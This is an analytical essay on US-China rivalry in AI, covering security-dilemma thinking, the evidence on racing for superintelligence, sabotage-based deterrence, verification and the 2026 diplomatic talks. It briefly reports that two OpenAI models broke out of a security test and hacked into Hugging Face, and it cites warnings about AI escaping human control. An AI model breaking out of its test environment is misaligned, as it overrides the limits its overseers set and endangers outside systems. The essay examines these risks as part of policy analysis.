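Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler proposed that policymakers cultivate a "security dilemma sensibility", the ability to see that fear may lie behind a rival's military policy and to recognize "the role that one's own actions may play in provoking that fear". Van Jackson, in *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, turns this into questions for officials. Before announcing a new base, arms sale, exercise or tariff, they should ask how it makes their country safer and how it will affect the rival's view of their intentions. When the rival does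 something alarming, they should ask how much it is reacting to their own actions.

Jackson tried to apply this approach while working in the Pentagon under President Obama and later as a critic of American policy. By his own account, governments rarely followed his advice, so his experience is a weak test of the approach. He also says that officials in both Washington and Beijing fear looking weak, an obstacle that better questions would not remove. The nearest thing to an experiment is Bell and Quek's study, in which reminding people that the dilemma is mutual did little to reduce their sense of threat. But an official could feel just as threatened after such a reminder and still choose to give notice of a military exercise.

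In 1984, Reagan began asking what the Soviet Union wanted, and he later found a Soviet leader who was ready to negotiate. Halifax asked the same question about Germany in June 1938 and concluded that if Hitler moved beyond the Sudetenland, it would be defensive, because Germany was worried about Czechoslovakia's treaties with France and the Soviet Union.

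## What do the United States and China assume about each other's AI plans?

Halifax had to judge the aims of one dictator, while Americans trying to understand China's plans for AI have to judge those of a ruling party, an army and many competing companies. Many have concluded that China is racing to build superintelligence and gain a lasting military lead. Critics reply that Americans are attributing their own ambition to Beijing. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "race", since a country can compete over AI for its army, for its economy or for superintelligence without pursuing all three.

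### Who says that China is racing

American alarm began in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned officials from American intelligence agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. One official later concluded that Altman had used the story as a sales pitch. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States start its own Manhattan Project. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had Pentagon contracts, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling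 President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

Much of this stemmed from a belief, which became popular in Washington under President Biden, that the first country to build AGI might quickly turn it into superintelligence and gain a dominance no rival could undo. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and fear of losing the race to AGI later became a major reason for keeping the restrictions.

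Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, gives a detailed version of the American case. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party is "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power, and that Chinese military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with and eventually surpass American forces. It does not say outright that Beijing is racing for superintelligence. The paper also describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, tighter chip controls have put American models 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Party uses them for repression at home and cyberattacks abroad.

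Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. But in the paper it also expects AI to speed up the development of better AI, which would turn a lead in computing power into a lasting lead in AI. On that view, being ahead in 2028 matters almost as much as it would in a race. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from some of the policies it recommends, such as stopping those companies from copying American models.

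### Is this mirror-imaging?

An article in Transformer calls the American picture of China a "two-dimensional mirror" for Americans' own fears and dreams of AGI. The article draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, and several co-authors. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its leaders had not made it a national priority. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought American companies were racing one another and using China as the excuse.

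Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, largely agree. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the race story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and add that some of these actors probably believe it while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Only those who believe the story can be mirror-imaging, so Altman was not doing so if he was making a sales pitch in 2017.

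The believers may be projecting their own view of the technology, that the first country to build very powerful AI will stay ahead. They do not seem to be projecting their motives, since Anthropic's paper presents the Party's aims as the opposite of a democracy's. An American who is sure that the first country will stay ahead, and who thinks the Party is ambitious, will naturally expect the Party to be racing to build it. McFarlane made the same kind of mistake about Soviet beliefs in 1983.

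Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, raises a different objection in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He doubts that a lead in AI models would matter as much as Anthropic thinks, but he does not accuse the company of attributing American aims to Beijing. Anthropic says that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Ding replies that armies took decades to adapt to electricity, which changed their communications, transport and logistics more than their weapons. He also points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. A Chinese laboratory could therefore match the best American model while Chinese factories and military units remained well behind in using AI.

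Ding also jokes that AGI is always two years away from being two years away. The joke is less convincing now that models have improved so quickly in 2026, and AI might help armies adapt faster than they adapted to electricity. But armies would still have to retrain to use better models. If Ding is right that this happens slowly, even a government that wanted to dominate the world would have less reason to risk everything to be first.

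### Armies and markets

The evidence that China is competing for military AI is strong. In a 2019 defence white paper, Beijing said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, admitted that its forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, and set a goal of making them world-class by mid-century. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. The Pentagon is doing much the same, and its budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

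Neither military needs to believe in superintelligence to want these things. A drone that can find its target when the enemy jams its radio is useful even if AI never becomes much more capable than it is now. Beijing's wish to surpass American forces is also poor evidence of what it would do with its strength, since the Soviet officers Hines interviewed had wanted superiority in order to be safe.

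Americans who assume that Beijing wants what Washington wants are largely right about the economic competition. Each government wants its own firms to use AI widely and other countries to depend on its technology. China's main AI programme, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the country's industries, mostly to raise growth and cope with demographic problems. The government's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Chinese companies have pursued customers abroad with cheap models that anyone can download.

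### The evidence on superintelligence

The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's current five-year plan, published in March 2026, says the country will explore paths towards AGI but sets no date. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes similar official wording, which lists AGI after agents, robots and swarms among the things to encourage. The Chinese term is also milder than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

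The dispute over "What Does China Want?", a 2025 study by Kang, Wong and Chan, bears on how much such wording can show. They drew on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, and traced phrases such as "struggle" and "the East is rising, the West declining". They concluded that China was a status quo power, more concerned with keeping the regime stable than with changing the world, and that its aims abroad were limited to borders, sovereignty and trade.

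The critics who thought Kang and his co-authors had missed Beijing's euphemisms could raise the same objection to counting mentions of AGI. A government might leave the word out because it has no interest in AGI, or because it wants to hide its interest from Washington. The critics also argued that China takes more risks as it grows stronger, and that objection applies here too. Beijing could keep its old aims and still become more willing to take risks on AI as its companies improve.

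Kang and his co-authors also help explain why people draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Anthropic cites censorship and mass surveillance in Xinjiang as reasons to fear a Chinese lead. But a regime that mainly feared its own population would do these things too. The surveillance harms the people of Xinjiang whatever its motive, but this other possible motive makes it weaker evidence of a plan to dominate other countries.

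Spending and chips are harder to disguise than public statements. Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors, while American companies are investing hundreds of billions. Zhipu, a leading Chinese laboratory, had raised about $2 billion by this spring, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer found no concerted effort by the Chinese government to centralize the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would need.

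A serious weakness of this comparison is that China may be spending less on enormous models because it cannot get the chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer chips and less money. American export controls have therefore made Chinese aims harder to read, because lower spending could reflect either an inability to race or a lack of desire to.

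How Beijing uses its chips is more revealing. If its leaders believed that the first country to build superintelligence would win everything, we would expect them to take chips from shopping apps and factories and give them to one project. Instead, they have urged everyone to use AI, which ties up chips in serving customers.

We can compare the two kinds of evidence using invented numbers. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Beijing is racing for superintelligence. She thinks 70 per cent of racing governments would leave the word "superintelligence" out of their plans, as would 90 per cent of the others, so its absence lowers her estimate only to 34 per cent. But if only 20 per cent of racing governments would leave scarce chips scattered among companies, compared with 90 per cent of the others, then seeing them scattered lowers her estimate further, to about 10 per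 cent. She should not go much lower, since a secret project might be using chips she has not counted. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

Some Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than their government. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in Hangzhou that AGI was only a beginning and that AI would become a superintelligence able to improve itself. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) calls this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached the idea. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post on the Chinese debate, reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but do not yet think much about superintelligence.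 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's account of 2025 is becoming outdated for the companies, though it may still describe the government.

The American government is not clearly racing for superintelligence either. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The administration has also let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently tried to win a race. According to an editor's note to Mei Yang's *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (2026) ("From 'AI' to 'Superintelligence'"), President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in official communications and policy documents. The change makes American statements about China harder to interpret, because an official who writes that China is racing for superintelligence may mean only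 that it is putting more robots in its factories.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, posted an essay by Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and even threaten human survival. The essay also warned that AI in military command leaves less time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

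This essay makes it harder to claim that nobody important in Beijing takes superintelligence seriously, but it does not show whether Beijing wants to build it. A leader who believes in an intelligence explosion has more reason to fear one, and may also have more reason to want his own country to reach superintelligence first. Qing expresses this fear and says that AI must always stay under human control, but does not propose slowing down. The essay recommends that governments leave industry room to experiment and develop better technology for spotting risks.

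The fear in the essay is probably sincere, at least among some officials, though the essay could also be diplomacy. It appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and it blames unnamed countries for export controls and the loss of trust between the great powers. Some readers may also take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, jacquesthibs notes, and the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can mean a looser "burst". Still, Qiushi is written in Chinese for Party officials, which makes it better evidence than a speech to foreigners. Vansittart valued Nazi broadcasts to Germans for the same reason. Two months before the essay, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the same risks that worried American researchers.

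### AlphaGo and other Chinese readings of the United States

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers saw the victory as a sign of American strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes a 2025 study which found that these researchers "consistently drew connections between Google DeepMind's capabilities and broader U.S. state power".

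A Chinese officer might easily assume that American companies do what their government asks, because a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse. The officer would be mirror-imaging about how the other country makes decisions, not about what it wants. The assumption was a poor guide to Google's behaviour in 2018, when the company gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video after its employees protested. It had become a better guide by 2025, when the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

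Americans make the corresponding assumption about China, with more justification. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model can find and exploit weaknesses in software by itself. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had access to it before anyone else. Ding sees some validity in this, because Chinese rules require companies to report such weaknesses to the government. But he cites a study that found the rules unclear about who must report and doubted that the ministry could handle all the reports.

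Some Chinese writers have noticed that the United States does not act as a unified whole. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), says that Washington treats AI as a tool of national security and is using the $500 billion Stargate computing project to consolidate its lead. But Zhou also points to press reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in Iran, while the Pentagon listed Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Zhou sees this as a deep contradiction within the government over who controls AI.

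Mei argues that Washington is turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. A Chinese analyst could reach that conclusion without projecting anything, because the administration's AI plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on 26 September 2026, just after a three-day summit with Xi, Trump told reporters that the country would not slow down because "we're leading China by a lot". The analyst could still mistake a slogan for a plan, since an administration that meant to deny China advanced AI whatever the consequences would hardly have approved the chip sales.

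Chinese commentators also blame American accidents on American character. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?"), published on Qiushi's website, Zhong Yan (2026) called the incident proof of what happens when a country leaves AI to the market and pays little attention to safety. This explanation may be partly right, but the models were pursuing the test's goal by means nobody had foreseen, and a Chinese model could do that too.

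Both governments suspect the motives of people who want to slow AI down. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and an attempt to hold China back. Trump said of Americans who wanted to slow AI that "what they wanna do is stop our progress". If an American laboratory warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, officials in Beijing may therefore see the warning as a trick and officials in Washington may think it helps China, even if the laboratory sincerely believes it.

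The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng takes a more relaxed view in *China's AI Strategy*, predicting that America's "AI bubble" will burst. A government that shared this opinion could focus on putting AI into factories and let the Americans waste their money. In this case, it may be safer for China to scorn the American effort than to respect it.

### Can a race story make itself true?

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is racing for superintelligence now, but they fear that it might feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called that story a dangerous fiction for the same reason. Chinese leaders might, for example, adopt the American belief after watching how the United States behaves.

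Suppose Chinese leaders see a 4 per cent chance that the first country to build superintelligence would gain lasting dominance. They count American dominance as a loss of 100, and a national project of their own would cost 5 and halve the expected loss. The project would reduce that loss by 0.04 × 50, or 2, which is less than its cost, so they do not start it. Then they watch American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. They think Americans would be 90 per cent likely to spend this much if the first country would gain lasting dominance, and 30 per cent likely if it would not. They should therefore raise their estimate to 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.288), or about 11 per cent. The project would now reduce their expected loss by about 5.5, so they start it.

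The Chinese leaders in this example reason correctly from what they know, but they may not know that some of the Americans were spending because they had heard that China was racing. If so, the spending is weaker evidence about the prize than they think, because a rumour about China helped cause it. Once the Chinese project begins, the Americans will take it as proof that the rumour was true.

Fear could have the same result even if nobody changes their mind about the technology. Patell and Guest doubt that any country could turn AI into lasting dominance, but they point out that foreign governments might still fear an American attempt and cut corners on safety to keep up. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, was relieved in December 2025 that Beijing did not seem to believe in AGI. In a remark that Qian quotes, he warned that a country that comes to the idea late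 has to pay more to catch up, and that "dangerous outcomes are very possible".

Describing AI development as a race also changes arguments within each country. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how officials and companies in both the United States and China cite competition with the other as a reason to regulate AI less. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new American plan, which opens with a line about global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it illustrates how talk of a race could weaken the case for regulation.

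AlphaGo impressed Chinese military researchers in 2016, and the Chinese government published its AI plan in 2017. The plan alarmed Americans, and in 2022 Washington restricted chip exports to China. This sequence is only suggestive evidence that each event led to the next. China's big programmes to build its own chip industry started years before the restrictions, as Anthropic points out, so American pressure did not create China's wish for independence, though it may have strengthened it.

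To show that the story was self-fulfilling, we would first need evidence that China had begun to race for superintelligence. Signs of a race could include the government gathering scarce chips into one project, making its best researchers work in secret, or stopping companies from publishing their models. The evidence on publication is mixed. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. But Zhou reports that by September Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu had all released powerful models for anyone to download. They did so partly to win customers, but a government seeking a lasting lead would have had good reason to forbid it.

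We would then need to know whether China had changed in response to the technology itself or to the American story of a race. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". If Beijing launched a crash programme because of that model, it would be reacting to a real capability, and would probably have done so even if no American had mentioned a race. Timing would help separate the two explanations, because a response to the story should follow American speeches and chip rules more closely than new models. Internal Chinese papers would be better evidence, if historians ever see them. They might also show that a secret project existed before the American controls, in which case the Americans who warned of a race were right from the start.

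The United States might also keep racing to develop AI even if China had other priorities, as it kept building Minuteman missiles after learning that the missile gap did not exist.

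## Can competition in military AI be limited without trusting the rival's motives?

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow limited their missiles without agreeing about each other's motives, because satellites and inspectors could count the missiles. AI is harder to count, and some people in Washington believe that falling behind in AI could be far worse than falling behind in missiles. A government that believes this has much less reason to risk holding back.

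The worse it is to be the only side that holds back, the more confident a government must be that its rival will hold back too. In the game in which the southern and northern governments each choose whether to arm, the south valued mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, mutual arming at 2 and restraint alone at 0. It therefore held back if it saw at least a 2/3 chance that the north would too. If the two are instead deciding whether to build an AI system that could give its owner a decisive lead, the south might value restraint alone at −10, with the other values unchanged. If *t* is the chance that the north holds back, restraint is then worth 4*t* − 10(1 − *t*), or 14*t* − 10, and building is still worth 2 + *t*. The south now holds back only if *t* is at least 12/13, or about 92 per cent.

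What is known about Beijing's aims doesn't justify that much confidence, and Chinese officials can hardly be that sure about Washington's. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit the race with less trust, though each still depends on assumptions about what the rival wants, believes and can see.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state close to gaining dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this prospect will deter it from trying. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Wang is the executive who bought the newspaper advertisement about winning the AI war. The sabotage might begin with spying on a laboratory's internal messages. Hackers could then covertly corrupt its training data or make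 its chips fail, and later attack its cooling and power systems openly. Missile strikes would be among the last options, and probably unnecessary.

The only motive this plan assumes is that states want to survive. A rival's superintelligence could threaten a state's survival whether the rival kept control of it or lost control, so Chinese leaders would not have to decide whether the Americans were ambitious or merely careless.

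The plan assumes much more about beliefs. Both governments have to think that a lead in AI could be decisive, and each has to know that the other thinks so. Otherwise, a government will neither expect the sabotage nor understand the reason for it. Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND Corporation, that most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. A government with that view might build a huge data centre for its factories and banks, and see an American cyberattack on it as unprovoked aggression. An American strategist who expected Beijing to recognise the attack as a warning about superintelligence would be mirror-imaging.

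Each side also has to see how far the other has got, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither can see this well enough. Chips and data centres are visible, but progress may come from better algorithms, which are not. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less computing power than its American rivals. Laboratories are also numerous and scattered, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies can report it. Spying would also cause trouble, because a government that caught foreign agents in a laboratory could not tell whether they had come to monitor its work or steal it.

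Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a Chinese project is close to superintelligence this year, and that American intelligence would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where this was true and 20 per cent of cases where it was not. The chance that an alarm is right would then be 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 per cent, so a president who acted on every alarm would attack an ordinary data centre about five times out of six.

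Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier objected that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage partly answers this objection. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that training runs often go wrong anyway, which would help to hide an attack. But a rival that blames a failed run on faulty chips learns nothing about the danger of trying again. Secret sabotage may therefore delay a project, but it can deter the rival only if the rival discovers the sabotage or already expects it.

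Mazarr also thinks the analogy with mutual assured destruction is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain from attacking first, while this plan depends on both being ready to do so. The plan could also make a fearful government more afraid, because that government could be attacked without having attacked anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments agree on what each step of escalation means, put large data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services. The plan looks much safer with those inspections, but it then depends on verification about as much as an arms control treaty would.

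### A race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. If so, a rival that saw the United States about to succeed might well attack first. An American project that escaped attack would still have to control a system stronger than any army, after developing it too quickly to test the controls properly. If the project did keep control, whoever ran the system would have enough power to overthrow American democracy.

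They conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a race that both join and 0 for restraint alone. If *t* is the probability that the other state holds back, a state should hold back when 10*t* is at least 2*t* + (1 − *t*), so *t* need only be 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

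Let *L* be how much worse it is to hold back alone than for both sides to race, and *B* how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than *L* / (*L* + *B*). In the southern government's case *L* is 12 and *B* is 1, so the chance must be above about 92 per cent. Katzke and Futerman's numbers make *L* 1 and *B* 8, which lowers the threshold to about 11 per cent. The formula does not establish which numbers are right. A government that accepts their argument will think that a race between both sides is nearly as bad as losing one, and that winning is not much better. One that thinks it could win safely will put *B* close to zero and hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will.

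Rival governments may not fear these dangers equally. The danger to democracy would trouble many Americans, but the Chinese Communist Party already rules without elections or independent courts, and its leaders might welcome more power. An American who expected them to fear the end of checks and balances would be projecting American priorities. Those leaders would still have reason to worry if a company or a faction of the army controlled the system.

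Katzke and Futerman also show how a government that only wants to survive might race despite knowing the risk. Suppose the US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the US holds back, which it considers equally disastrous. It builds, because 10 is less than 20. It could decide to hold back without trusting China's motives, but it would need evidence that brings the 20 per cent below 10, such as a reliable way of knowing that no Chinese project exists.

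### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. A country that led in writing software might still take years to test a new drug or manufacture a new weapon, so no single moment would offer total victory or justify a desperate attack. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each gathers better intelligence, keeps investing to avoid falling far behind, and above all makes its society harder to damage.

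Resilience is useful whatever the rival wants. A power grid that can survive a cyberattack is protected whether the attack comes from an expansionist China, a frightened China, a criminal gang or a model that has escaped from an American laboratory. Resilience also reduces the harm from misjudging any of them. In the southern government's game, it would raise the payoff for holding back alone, so holding back would require less trust.

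The promise not to attack is weaker because, as Mazarr accepts, the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. He may also be wrong that change will be gradual. AI already helps develop better AI, and if that suddenly sped up progress, a country content to stay a few months behind might find itself unable to catch up. Even if change is gradual, a government that expects a sudden leap may panic.

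One of his measures could also defeat another. He recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure to protect it from a first strike. But a government that puts its chips in secret or underground sites looks as if it has something to hide, and its progress becomes harder for foreign intelligence to follow. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose the opposite, an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, and cite the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers vulnerable. But a government may not want to leave its country undefended to reassure another, as McNamara found with Kosygin.

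### Promises from a country that may become much stronger

Costly signals like the northern troop cut work badly here because a government on its way to a decisive lead in AI could make almost any sacrifice today and recover the loss later. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use such a lead to threaten their survival. They find that spending resources is not enough to show peaceful intent, because an aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to spend them on being left alone until its AI is ready.

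A penalty for breaking the promise could work, but only if it were at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If an ambitious government values dominance at 1,000 and would lose 50 in reputation and trade by breaking the promise, it will break it. The penalty may also shrink as the country's power grows, since a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI, and other countries might no longer be able to punish such a powerful country. The leaders who made the promise may also have left office, a point Rosato makes about intentions in general.

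Patell and Guest examine several measures that the US government could take fairly soon. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, appoint officials known for restraint, limit the secrecy of weapons programmes, or give Congress more say before a first strike. A 2014 bill on war powers, which never passed, defined a significant conflict as one involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack by AI weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Some signals might also alarm the people they were meant to calm. For example, if the Pentagon rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, foreign governments might conclude that it had invented something new.

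Chinese officials might also be less impressed by a required vote in Congress than Americans would expect. They are used to a legislature that does not reject its leaders' proposals, so they might see the vote as a formality, as American analysts might if China's legislature gained the same power.

Some of the stronger measures would make the promise harder to break. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. The United States could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. But a country strong enough to conquer its rivals might be strong enough to take its chips back, and engineers would have to ensure that false reports of an attack could not trigger the weapons. Patell and Guest think Washington would be very unlikely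 to agree to anything like this now.

There is more hope of limiting competition when the rival is uncertain whether AI will threaten it. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30 per cent chance that AI could give any country a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it against China's survival. The combined chance is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 per cent. If they would launch a preventive attack only above 5 per cent, measures that reduced the last figure from 40 to 30 would be enough, because the combined chance would fall to 4.5 per cent. They would still not trust the United States very much.

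### What inspectors could check

If a rival agreed not to build superintelligence, other countries would have to believe that its known AI systems were as limited as it said and that it had no others. Patell and Guest consider both claims difficult to verify. Tests may miss some of what a known model can do, and anyone with a copy can cheaply retrain it to drop its safeguards. To rule out secret models, inspectors might have to track large numbers of chips across the country.

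Inspections can also reveal too much, since an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is complying may see enough to help a rival attack it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and both are in wide use. Katzke and Futerman think that AI in general has both features. They are more optimistic about monitoring a superintelligence project, since it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and a government could keep these separate from the computers its army uses.

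Katzke and Futerman admit that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. DeepSeek's success makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Counting chips would still be useful, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and a country with few chips would find it harder to hide a very large project. Hendrycks and his co-authors also imagine an AI inspector that would read a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was complying, though they call the idea speculative.

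Imperfect verification can change the southern government's decision. Suppose undetected northern cheating still leaves the south with −10, but cheating that inspectors catch in time leaves it with 1.5. If inspectors would catch nine cases in ten, restraint alone is worth 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 10, or 0.35, and the chance of northern restraint needed to justify southern restraint falls from 92 to about 62 per cent. If they would catch only half, it falls to 86 per cent. The north would also have less reason to cheat if it expected the south to find out, so the actual chance of northern restraint should rise. These benefits depend on inspectors reporting the cheating before the north has built up its lead.

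A rule about how drones choose their targets would be much harder to verify. An army could use a software update to let a drone fire without human permission, and satellites would not detect the change. Inspectors would therefore be least able to enforce the limits most relevant to an ordinary war.

### The 2024 statement and the talks of 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". No one can check whether either country complies, but both have an interest in complying because neither leadership wants a machine to start a nuclear war or to make its most important decision. The statement does not cover AI in early warning. An officer who had learned to trust the software might believe a false alarm like the one Petrov dismissed in 1983.

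The next round of diplomacy began when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Liu (2026) observes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that both sides spoke of "strategic stability" but meant different things. Washington presented the meeting as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship. When news came in July that the United States wanted talks on AI, Chinese state media and commentators said the reason was that Washington feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). They did not consider that Washington might also be afraid of AI itself.

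On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes two views on whether trust must come first. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the system did not need strategic trust first, only an acknowledgement that both countries were vulnerable.

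Trump and Xi approved a dialogue and an incident channel later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The accounts of their November meeting in Shenzhen differ much more.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet next by November | "AI Dialogue", to meet next in November |
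| September channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| November, military use | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | No agreement mentioned |
| November, human control | SI must not be autonomous in major military actions | Xi said AI must always stay under human control |

The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing kept using "AI". The difference may not matter in practice, since Washington now uses the new name for the whole technology, but it could confuse an official who has to decide whether a misbehaving trading program counts as an incident.

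The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported on 11 November that Bessent had said a US-China dialogue on AI was under way (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Trump spoke afterwards of "minimum guardrails" and said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The statement about military AI came from Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

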